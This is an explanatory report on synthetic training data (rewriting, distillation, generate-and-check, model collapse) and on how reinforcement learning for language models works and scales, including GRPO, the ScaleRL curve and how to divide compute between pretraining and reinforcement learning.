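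### Rewriting web documents

To rewrite a web page, a developer gives it to a model with an instruction, such as to turn it into a tutorial, and adds the result to the training text. In an example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), the source page traces the Delphi method, a way of polling experts, to American military work in the 1950s and 1960s. The rewritten version adds no new facts, but it presents the same facts as the answer to a question a user might ask about where the method came from.

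When a model rewrites text to make training data, its instructions can matter more than its size. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had models rewrite pages in many formats. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged their scores over twelve benchmarks. Training on the best corpus of ordinary web text gave a score of 13.8. Rewriting pages as mathematics problems raised it to 15.3 and rewriting them as tables to 14.8, but rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia lowered it to 13.1. A rewriting model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 1 billion.

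*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, calls rewriting the dominant approach to making synthetic data. It lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers reported using rewriting heavily or gaining from it. In the Kimi K2 technical report, a model trained on ten passes over the original text answered 23.8% of short factual questions correctly, while one trained on a single pass over ten different rewrites answered 28.9%.

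### Generating text from a stronger model

A developer can also ask a capable model to write from its own knowledge. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, took keywords from web pages and had Mistral 7B, an open model, write textbook chapters about them. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens, and many included exercises. The web pages supplied only the topics, so the facts came from Mistral's parameters. Training a student model on a stronger model's output is a form of distillation.

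Synthetic text, much of it written with OpenAI's GPT-4o, made up 40% of the training tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, so a model can outperform the one that generated much of its synthetic training data in some subjects. Kang and colleagues note that Phi-4's developers also acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

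### Generating many solutions and checking them

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a model asked to split 8,633 into two factors can propose many pairs, and a program can multiply each pair until it finds that 89 × 97 is correct. The developer keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer and trains the model on it. If the model succeeds on 5% of attempts, fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Training on the successes should make the model more likely to solve similar problems on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check, but the model learns from its attempts as training goes on.

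The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method after pretraining to build its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. It sampled several answers to each problem from an earlier version of the model and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. For some problems, it checked the answers with another model instead of a program. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned its base model on the whole set. It then used the same examples to teach reasoning to smaller pretrained models from the Qwen and Llama families, with R1 as the stronger teacher.

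### Where new information can come from

One objection to training a model on its own writing is that the writing can't add information about the world. Let W be the facts about the world, T the model's training text, and S the text it writes without any further input. S depends on W only through T, so S can't contain more information about W than T does. This is the data processing inequality, written I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T). For example, if a model trained before an election writes a hundred articles about the winner, the articles give no evidence about the result beyond what was in its training text.

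The argument shows that a model cannot discover an unrecorded fact just by writing about it, but the model may still get better at using what T already contains, because the inequality does not account for the work needed to extract it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, had to play millions of games against itself to become strong. It used compute to search through many possible moves and learned from the ones that led to wins. A language model does something similar when it works through a long proof and then trains on the result.

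The order of training text can affect how much a model learns from it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, joined each web page to several rewrites of it. Putting the original after its rewrites worked slightly better than putting it before them. They suspect the model learns more this way because recovering a detailed page from looser versions is harder than the reverse.

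The argument also assumes that the model gets no further input, but in practice it usually does. A model that rewrites a document it has never read adds that document's facts to its output. Often, though, the student model reads both the original and the rewrite, so those facts are not new to it. Yu and Xiong tested this case with a rewriting model that they had rewarded for staying faithful to its source. They trained students with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. On nine benchmarks, adding the rewrites was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as repeating the originals. This is good evidence that ordinary training leaves much of a text unlearned, but it is not quite proof, because the rewriting model had learned from far more text than the students and some of that knowledge may have influenced its wording.

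*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) avoids that problem by training the generator on the student's own corpus. It finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write the second given the first, and uses that model to produce new documents. Any gain must come from relations between documents that the student would not otherwise have learned.

Distillation can add facts that are new to the student model, because the teacher model learned them from its own training text. It can't account for the strongest model's knowledge, since that model has no stronger teacher.

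A checker adds information too, at most one bit for each pass or fail. If only one attempt in a thousand passes, learning which one provides about ten bits, as much as ten yes-or-no answers can. The kind of information depends on the checker. A program that multiplies numbers adds only what arithmetic already implies, but a laboratory test or a user's crash report can add a fact about the world that no training text contained.

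### How much synthetic text to mix in

Three sets of experiments varied the share of synthetic text in pretraining and reached different answers.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Measure | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion | 1 to 50 billion | Loss on varied English text | about 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | Twelve benchmarks | 60% to 80% |
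| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | about 1 trillion | Perplexity and question answering | about 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | about 1 trillion | Perplexity and question answering | about 25% |

Kang and colleagues did the largest study, with more than 1,000 models. Outside the sweep in the table, these had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on rewritten pages alone learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web pages. But at the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds originals reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast. Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. Their figure of 30% is approximate, because the detailed sweep tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The baseline was also unfiltered web pages, so part of the gain may come from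 cleaning up bad pages, which a filter can do with less compute.

Niklaus and colleagues found gains at every synthetic share from 10% to 90%. Their optimum is probably higher because many of their rewrites contain questions and answers, as do many of their benchmarks. They warn that a closer match in format does not mean the data is better. Rewritten text lowered scores on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. Leaving out the original web text cut the average score from 14.3 to 12.3 for tutorials, but only from 15.3 to 15.2 for mathematics problems.

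In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text rose with the size of the model. The comparison at 6 billion parameters tested only 0%, 12.5% and 25%, so the optimum could be higher. Kang and colleagues saw a slight trend in the other direction, with larger models tolerating less rewritten text. No single share was best across all these results, but in all of them a mixture of real and synthetic text beat real text alone.

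### Whether rewriting can replace missing text

DatologyAI tested how well synthetic text makes up for a shortage of real text. It trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy over 14 benchmarks. A model trained twice on the same 10 billion real tokens scored 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with continuations of the same documents by Llama 3.1 8B raised the score to 46.2%, which matched a model trained on 20 billion real tokens. With DatologyAI's more elaborate rewrites, the score reached 50.4%. DatologyAI acknowledges that the continuations may have helped because Llama was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could add knowledge that wasn't in the documents.

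In a larger test, DatologyAI trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, 40% of them synthetic. The model scored 63.7%, against 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. It matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23 billion tokens. This comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting, because DatologyAI rewrote pages it had already selected for quality. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the resulting data. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of rewriting. Half the training text was always high-quality web pages, and the other half was either low-quality pages or rewrites of low-quality pages. Using the rewrites raised the score from 45.6% to 48.6%.

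Each additional rewrite of the same page helps less. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million real tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times. At 32 rewrites per document, the rewrites were as useful as having 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain was levelling off. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting the model's reasoning between them raised the figure to 1.80.

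Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put this levelling-off into the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of repeated or rewritten ones. η, between 0 and 1, is the average value of a repeated or rewritten token relative to a fresh one. It falls as D′ grows, so the total benefit of these tokens approaches a ceiling. The table gives that ceiling as a multiple of the fresh text, calculated from the fitted constants for models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

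| Parameters | Most that rewriting can add | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 18× | 11× |
| 600 million | 0.7× | 4× |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.03× | 1.5× |

On these figures, endless rewriting would give a model with 7 billion parameters the equivalent of only 3% more text, which conflicts with the large gains DatologyAI measured at 8 billion. There are reasons to doubt the 7 billion estimate, which is extrapolated from models with at most 600 million parameters. The rewriting model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model would be learning from a weaker one. The formula also caps η at 1, so it can't represent rewrites worth more than a fresh web page, which both DatologyAI and Yu and Xiong found. But Qin and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, which is closer to what pretraining optimizes than benchmark scores are. It is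 fair to conclude that rewriting clearly improves small models, but no public work has measured its value for frontier models, since the controlled experiments stop at about 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

### Model collapse

All the experiments so far used synthetic text for one round of training. If each new model learns from the output of the last, errors can build up over many rounds, and the models lose variety and accuracy, a problem called model collapse.

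Repeatedly fitting a bell curve to its own samples shows how model collapse happens. Suppose the first curve has a variance of 1. We draw 100 random samples from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. We then repeat this with samples from each new curve. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. This is smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the fitted variance is, on average, slightly too small. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that the expected variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n each generation, where n is the number of samples. With 100 samples, it falls by 1% a generation, reaching 0.37 after 100 generations and 0.007 after 500.

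A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance at 1 but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero. This happens because random errors multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, so a typical sequence of curves narrows. The average variance stays at 1 only because rare sequences become extremely wide.

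When language models are trained on the output of earlier models, they lose rare material first. If one document in a million mentions a certain fact, a random sample of a million documents has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample can't reproduce the fact, so later models trained on its output won't learn it unless someone adds real text that contains it.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations for all of them, fine-tuned a new copy on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well and produced strange passages more often. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept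 a random 10% of the original articles in the training data for each round, performance fell only slightly.

The paper appeared in *Nature* and led to many predictions that AI models would get worse as they trained on AI-generated text. But the experiment was a harsh test. The model was small, and the team removed most of the real text after the first round and generated new text with beam search, a method that favours the most probable wording and so reduces variety.

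In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. The larger amount of data did not fully explain the difference, since an equally large collection of purely synthetic stories still led to worse models.

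They explained the difference with a simple mathematical model. If synthetic data replace the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error has a limit. Accumulating data worked less well for their image models, and a face generator still got slowly worse and lost details such as glasses.

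### Later findings on both sides

Much of the later dispute is about what counts as avoiding collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues meant that error stays bounded, even if it doesn't disappear. Others ask whether the final model is as good as one trained only on real data, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulating synthetic data made the final model worse. According to Kang and colleagues, Elvis Dohmatob and others reported that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse, both in theory and in a model with 124 million parameters. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still warns about small shares of synthetic data.

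The larger experiments are more reassuring. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse after one round of training on rewritten pages. Training on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch did show some of the predicted damage, especially with small amounts of data. This makes sense because a model that rewrites pages gets its subject matter from human text, while one that writes textbooks relies on its own, narrower knowledge.

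A steady supply of new human text helps even when nobody can tell it apart from synthetic text. In the bell-curve example, if ten of every hundred samples come from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its true value instead of falling to zero. Turgeman and Tirer proved that if old samples also stay in the collection, any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, eventually brings the fitted curve back to the true one, though this can take a long time. With batches of equal size that are 90% synthetic, halving the squared error in the mean takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with about twice as many when less than half of each batch is synthetic.

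The order of the training data may also matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that mixing in synthetic data throughout training leaves a lasting error. Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards can reduce this error. The proof concerns a simple statistical model, but small language models trained on Wikipedia text behaved the same way.

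Runaway collapse is therefore unlikely if a developer keeps human text, adds more of it and selects synthetic text carefully. A smaller, lasting loss of quality is harder to rule out. Synthetic text may be the worse choice when more human text is available, but some distortion may be worth accepting when the alternative is a fifth pass over the same pages.

### Errors, sameness and cost

A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge. Some mistakes do little harm. When Niklaus and colleagues inspected 1,000 mathematics problems written by SmolLM2, a small open model, only 68% had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's problems were better than models trained on Qwen3's, which always included a solution. A false date or an invented medical fact is probably more harmful, particularly on an obscure subject where the student may never see a correct version.

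SmolLM2 may have performed better because its writing was more varied. Of Qwen3's 1,000 problems, 115 began with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Across six model families, those with more uniform formatting tended to produce less useful training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, which may explain part of its lead.

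Rewriting is cheap if a small model does it. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of H100 time, which would cost about $29,000 at $2 an hour. At the same rate, 30 trillion tokens would cost about $1.8 million. An earlier dataset called REWIRE used a rewriting model with 70 billion parameters. At its rate, 30 trillion tokens would cost about $53 million, more than a third of the $140 million estimated earlier for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Generating and checking can cost much more for each useful token. If one attempt in a thousand passes and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the developer must generate 10 million tokens for every solution it keeps.

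### Fields without a reliable checker

Checking works well for arithmetic, formal proofs and programs with good tests. For other tasks, the developer often has to use another model as the judge, and on hard problems even a small error rate can mean that most of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, and the judge accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. For every 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so 71% of the new training examples are wrong. More attempts produce more examples but don't improve that proportion.

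If the model judging synthetic data is similar to the model that wrote it, it may share that model's weaknesses and accept its mistakes. For work such as legal advice, historical judgment or business strategy, a developer may need to check the data with human experts, who are slow and expensive, or against real outcomes, which can take years to arrive.

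## How reinforcement learning works, and how its gains scale

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at tasks that a program can check, such as a competition problem with a known answer or broken code with a set of tests. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning the model writes, is called a rollout. When developers use synthetic data, they generate and check solutions, keep the correct ones, and train on them later. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from wrong answers, and the latest version of the model generates each new batch of rollouts.

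### From rollouts to new parameters

Many developers use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to the same problem, and a program scores each one, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To get each rollout's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the rollout's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Backpropagation then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one.

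If the model writes eight rollouts and two are correct, the average score is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore pushes towards each correct rollout three times as hard as it pushes away from each wrong one. The table gives the advantages for other results.

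| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the scores despite the compute used to generate the rollouts. This happens often with hard problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight rollouts fail 92% of the time. With 64 rollouts, the figure falls to 53%.

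Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so one update can discourage a sensible step because the solution later went wrong. Over many rollouts, the updates to steps that appear equally often in successes and failures tend to cancel out. GRPO also limits each update. In a typical setting, it stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the rollout.

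Program-checked rewards are fairly new to the standard recipe. Nathan Lambert, who directs the research organisation Trillium Labs, traces the recipe's history in a November 2026 talk (Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, learned from a second model trained to predict which answers people preferred. Developers added program-checked rewards in 2024, and R1 made them the centre of post-training in 2025. Some developers now use reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field, then distil them into one.

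### How much compute goes into it

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Because that share was so small, ten times as much reinforcement learning would have added only about a third to the model's total compute. Another tenfold increase, however, would have more than tripled the new total.

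Other companies soon made the first of those jumps. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The coding company Cursor went further, according to its *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The model had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, on the same pretrained model, and its post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. Cursor did not say how large the base model was, and pretraining compute is easier to exceed when the model is small.

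SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI consultancy, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone. Lambert presents the consultancy's estimates that the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute used for pretraining fell from 67% to 7% between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates, and all the shares are of the two companies' entire compute, so they aren't directly comparable with R1-Zero's 3.75%.

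Pretraining compute can grow even as its share of the total shrinks. If the two companies' total compute tripled every year, it grew about 20-fold over the period. Pretraining compute would then have roughly doubled, while post-training compute would have grown more than 200-fold.

Much of this compute goes into long rollouts. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median took 7 minutes for mathematics and science but 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model went through 249 rounds of acting and reading the results. Using a language model as the judge adds further compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models' chains of thought for misbehaviour adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored rollouts.

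A method that works in a short run can stop improving in a long one, so having the chips is not enough. In 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively.

### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out which methods keep improving. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the team recorded the share of correct answers, called the pass rate. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

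R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

The table applies the formula to two invented methods. Both start at a pass rate of 20% and have a B of 2. The fast method has a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 52%. The slow method has a midpoint of 4,000 and a ceiling of 61%.

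| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| 2,000 | 36.0% | 28.2% |
| 4,000 | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| 8,000 | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| 16,000 | 51.5% | 58.6% |
| 32,000 | 51.9% | 60.4% |

Successive doublings add 5.8, 12.3, 12.3, 5.8 and 1.8 points to the slow method's score, so returns grow before they shrink. A developer who stopped the comparison at 4,000 hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found that early comparisons can also favor the wrong method when the methods are real, and they recommend choosing by the fitted ceiling instead of the early score.

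They combined the best choices from their experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For the larger Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours closely predicted results up to 45,000. These forecasts are good, but they reach only two or three times as far as the measurements, while developers extend pretraining curves by factors of hundreds. Very short runs are of little use for forecasting because their results fit many different ceilings. The team ignored roughly the first 1,500 hours of each run, and three repeats of one run gave ceilings that differed by about 2 points either way.

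The methods differed in their ceilings as well as their speed. ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 61%, higher than those of the recipes behind the DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax reasoning models. Fixing a rounding problem had one of the largest effects. Developers use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to train on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The size of an update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small differences distort the update. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

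Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on performance. Other changes mostly saved time. For example, when the model kept generating rollouts while another set of chips updated its parameters, it reached about the same ceiling with less compute.

A higher ceiling is hard to credit to any one ingredient. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions still reached about the same ceiling. With the other choices in place, even the 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. Several of the choices seem to prevent the same kinds of instability, so removing one often does little harm if the others remain.

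A model that has stopped improving under one training method may still improve under another. In September 2026, Cognition, which makes coding agents, applied further reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that its developer had already trained heavily on coding tasks. The model's scores on four coding benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 5.8 points, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Cognition did not say how much compute this took, and it changed the algorithm, so we can't tell whether K3 had yet to reach the limit of its earlier training or the new training raised that limit.

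### How this differs from pretraining's power law

Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), a power law like pretraining's but with a much larger exponent. Khatri and colleagues found a B of about 2 for their recipe, so doubling the compute removes about three quarters of the remaining gap. In pretraining, the corrected Chinchilla constants give an exponent of 0.178, so a doubling removes only 12% of the reducible loss. A reinforcement learning run can therefore achieve most of its possible gain within a few doublings of compute, while pretraining improves slowly over many orders of magnitude.

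The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the pretraining law assumes that the developer enlarges the model and adds fresh text as compute grows, while the ScaleRL curve describes one model repeatedly going over the same problems. Pretraining would also level off if the model and the text stayed the same. When Khatri and colleagues switched to Scout, a larger model, it beat the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. To keep making gains, a developer therefore has to raise the ceiling with a better base model, a better method or a longer reasoning budget, and probably with new problems too.

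The shape of the curve also depends on what researchers measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained game-playing programs, without any language model, on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores were hard to forecast, so the team compared every pair of programs on the same fixed set of levels. They counted the higher score on each level as a win and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

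Each tenfold increase in compute raised the best Elo rating by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. A lead of 224 points means winning about 78% of comparisons. The team checked its predictions at ten times the compute of the runs used for fitting, then used them to plan a run at a hundred times, which set a record of 54.0% on Craftax.

A straight-line rise in Elo and the ScaleRL curve can describe the same progress, even though only the ScaleRL curve has a ceiling. The chance of beating an opponent rated D points lower is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). If the rating rises by 224 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the chance of beating a fixed opponent is 1/(1 + (M/C)^0.56), where C is compute and M is the compute at which the two players are equally strong. This is the ScaleRL formula with a starting value of zero, a ceiling of 100% and a B of 0.56. The rating can keep rising after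 the win rate levels off near 100%, as long as there are stronger opponents to beat.

Even the Elo study found an irregular pattern in Craftax, where the best model size did not always rise with compute. The team links this to interference, in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on another, and argues that no scaling law will hold for every environment.

### How many rollouts per problem

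The total number of rollouts in a run is the number of problems per update, times the rollouts per problem, times the number of updates. With 32 problems per update, a total of 1,024,000 rollouts allows 4,000 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 500 updates with 64. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared such choices in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 hours of Nvidia H200 time. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tried between 8 and 2,048 rollouts per problem.

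The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Training with few rollouts per problem brought quick improvement because it allowed frequent updates, but training with more rollouts overtook it as compute grew. On easy problems, which the main model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number stopped rising at about 512 rollouts.

On hard problems, which the model solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best group size was smaller. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success, and they helped the model solve more of the hard problems at least once in four attempts. But they also used a lot of compute on problems the model never solved, and the average score rose faster with more frequent updates on problems where it had some success. On easy problems, large groups mainly made the model more reliable, so that all four attempts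 succeeded more often.

If the model learned each problem separately, theory would favour more updates rather than larger groups. Cheng and colleagues think larger groups work better in practice because problems interfere with each other. An update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another, and some problems the model had solved about half the time ended with a pass rate near zero. At equal compute, larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

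The number of different problems in each update mattered less than the number of rollouts per problem. On the easy set, the first changed the final score by 1.9% and the second by 9.2%. The total supply of problems also mattered, because with only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of rollouts per problem never exceeded 256, and 512 led to overfitting. Reinforcement learning can therefore also run short of data, in this case useful problems rather than text.

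### The cost of writing, learning and grading

Counting only rollouts leaves out the compute used to update the model and score its answers. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divide total compute into writing rollouts, updating the model and scoring answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, varying the split while keeping the total roughly constant.

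With simple program-checked rewards, the 3-billion-parameter model did best when about 72% of compute went to updates. The best share fell to about 44% when the rewards came from a process reward model, which scores the steps of the reasoning as well as the answer. It fell because grading used compute from the same budget. The grader had 7 billion parameters, so processing a rollout once took more than twice as much arithmetic as generating it.

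The best split also depended on how Wilhelm and Kao measured success. The split with the highest accuracy on separate mathematics tests often involved more updating than the split with the highest process reward. But the best accuracies under the different kinds of reward were all between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, where chance alone can move a score by about 2 points. The experiments used only two rollouts per problem and updated a small set of added parameters. Wilhelm and Kao do not claim a general rule, and their results are better evidence that grading can take a lot of compute than that any particular split is best.

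### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers can't use the same compute for both reinforcement learning and pretraining a better base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in chess, where even small models can learn to play reasonably well. They pretrained models to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them on puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

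The team combined four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 reinforcement learning runs. One formula summarises the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/10^20)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first attempt, and C is the reinforcement learning compute in FLOP. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The first term, f(L), is the model's score after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The function g gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in this compute.

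For puzzles of medium difficulty, f(L) is 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85L). A model with a pretraining loss of 0.50 should therefore solve 24% of the puzzles after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and one with a loss of 0.45 should solve 43%. These losses are for predicting chess moves, so they aren't comparable with losses on text. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens also adds 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

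Shen and colleagues combined this formula with a Chinchilla formula fitted to chess and searched for the best way to divide each compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at the budget where the best model had 50 million parameters to about 28% at the budget where it had 680 million. At small budgets, starting reinforcement learning early wasted compute because the base model was too weak, but extra pretraining helped less as budgets grew.

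Ignoring the small amount of compute used for fine-tuning, a 28% share means reinforcement learning gets 39% as much compute as pretraining. This ratio is about ten times R1-Zero's and well below Cursor's. A developer does not need to find the exact optimum, because nearby splits gave almost the same predicted score.

The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on how people will use the model. When models got 16 attempts at each puzzle and only one had to succeed, reinforcement learning helped the larger models very little and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often a better use of compute. A developer who plans to generate many answers and check them should therefore put a larger share of compute into pretraining than one whose users will see a single answer.

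The chess results also measure compute in FLOP rather than time, so the split they find optimal may not be optimal in dollars. According to the team, 2,000 updates of the model with 50 million parameters took about 160 hours of H200 time. Even if every rollout had run to its maximum length, training would have used only about 1% of the arithmetic the chips could have done in that time at full speed. Small models use large chips inefficiently, so the gap should be narrower for frontier models, but generating text one token at a time is inefficient for large models too.

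Two studies suggest that the link between the stages extends beyond chess. Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text, then applied reinforcement learning to 14 versions saved at points from 10 to 200 billion tokens. Versions with lower pretraining loss improved faster and ended with higher scores. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush at Cursor describes further pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on code before large-scale reinforcement learning, and reports that lower loss after the first phase led to better results after the second. Neither study tested how to divide a budget between the two stages.

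### Why the chess formula has a limited range

The chess formula can't hold at every scale, because it adds the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. A model that solved 60% of the puzzles and gained 10 points per increase would reach 110% after five increases. Shen and colleagues derived the formula as a straight-line approximation to the middle of an S-shaped curve like ScaleRL's, and it fails as a model nears its ceiling. On the easiest puzzles, their strongest models were already levelling off.

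Only the 20-million-parameter models trained for long enough to show their ceilings. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for versions with lower pretraining loss, so longer reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak base model. Finding the larger models' ceilings would have taken about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

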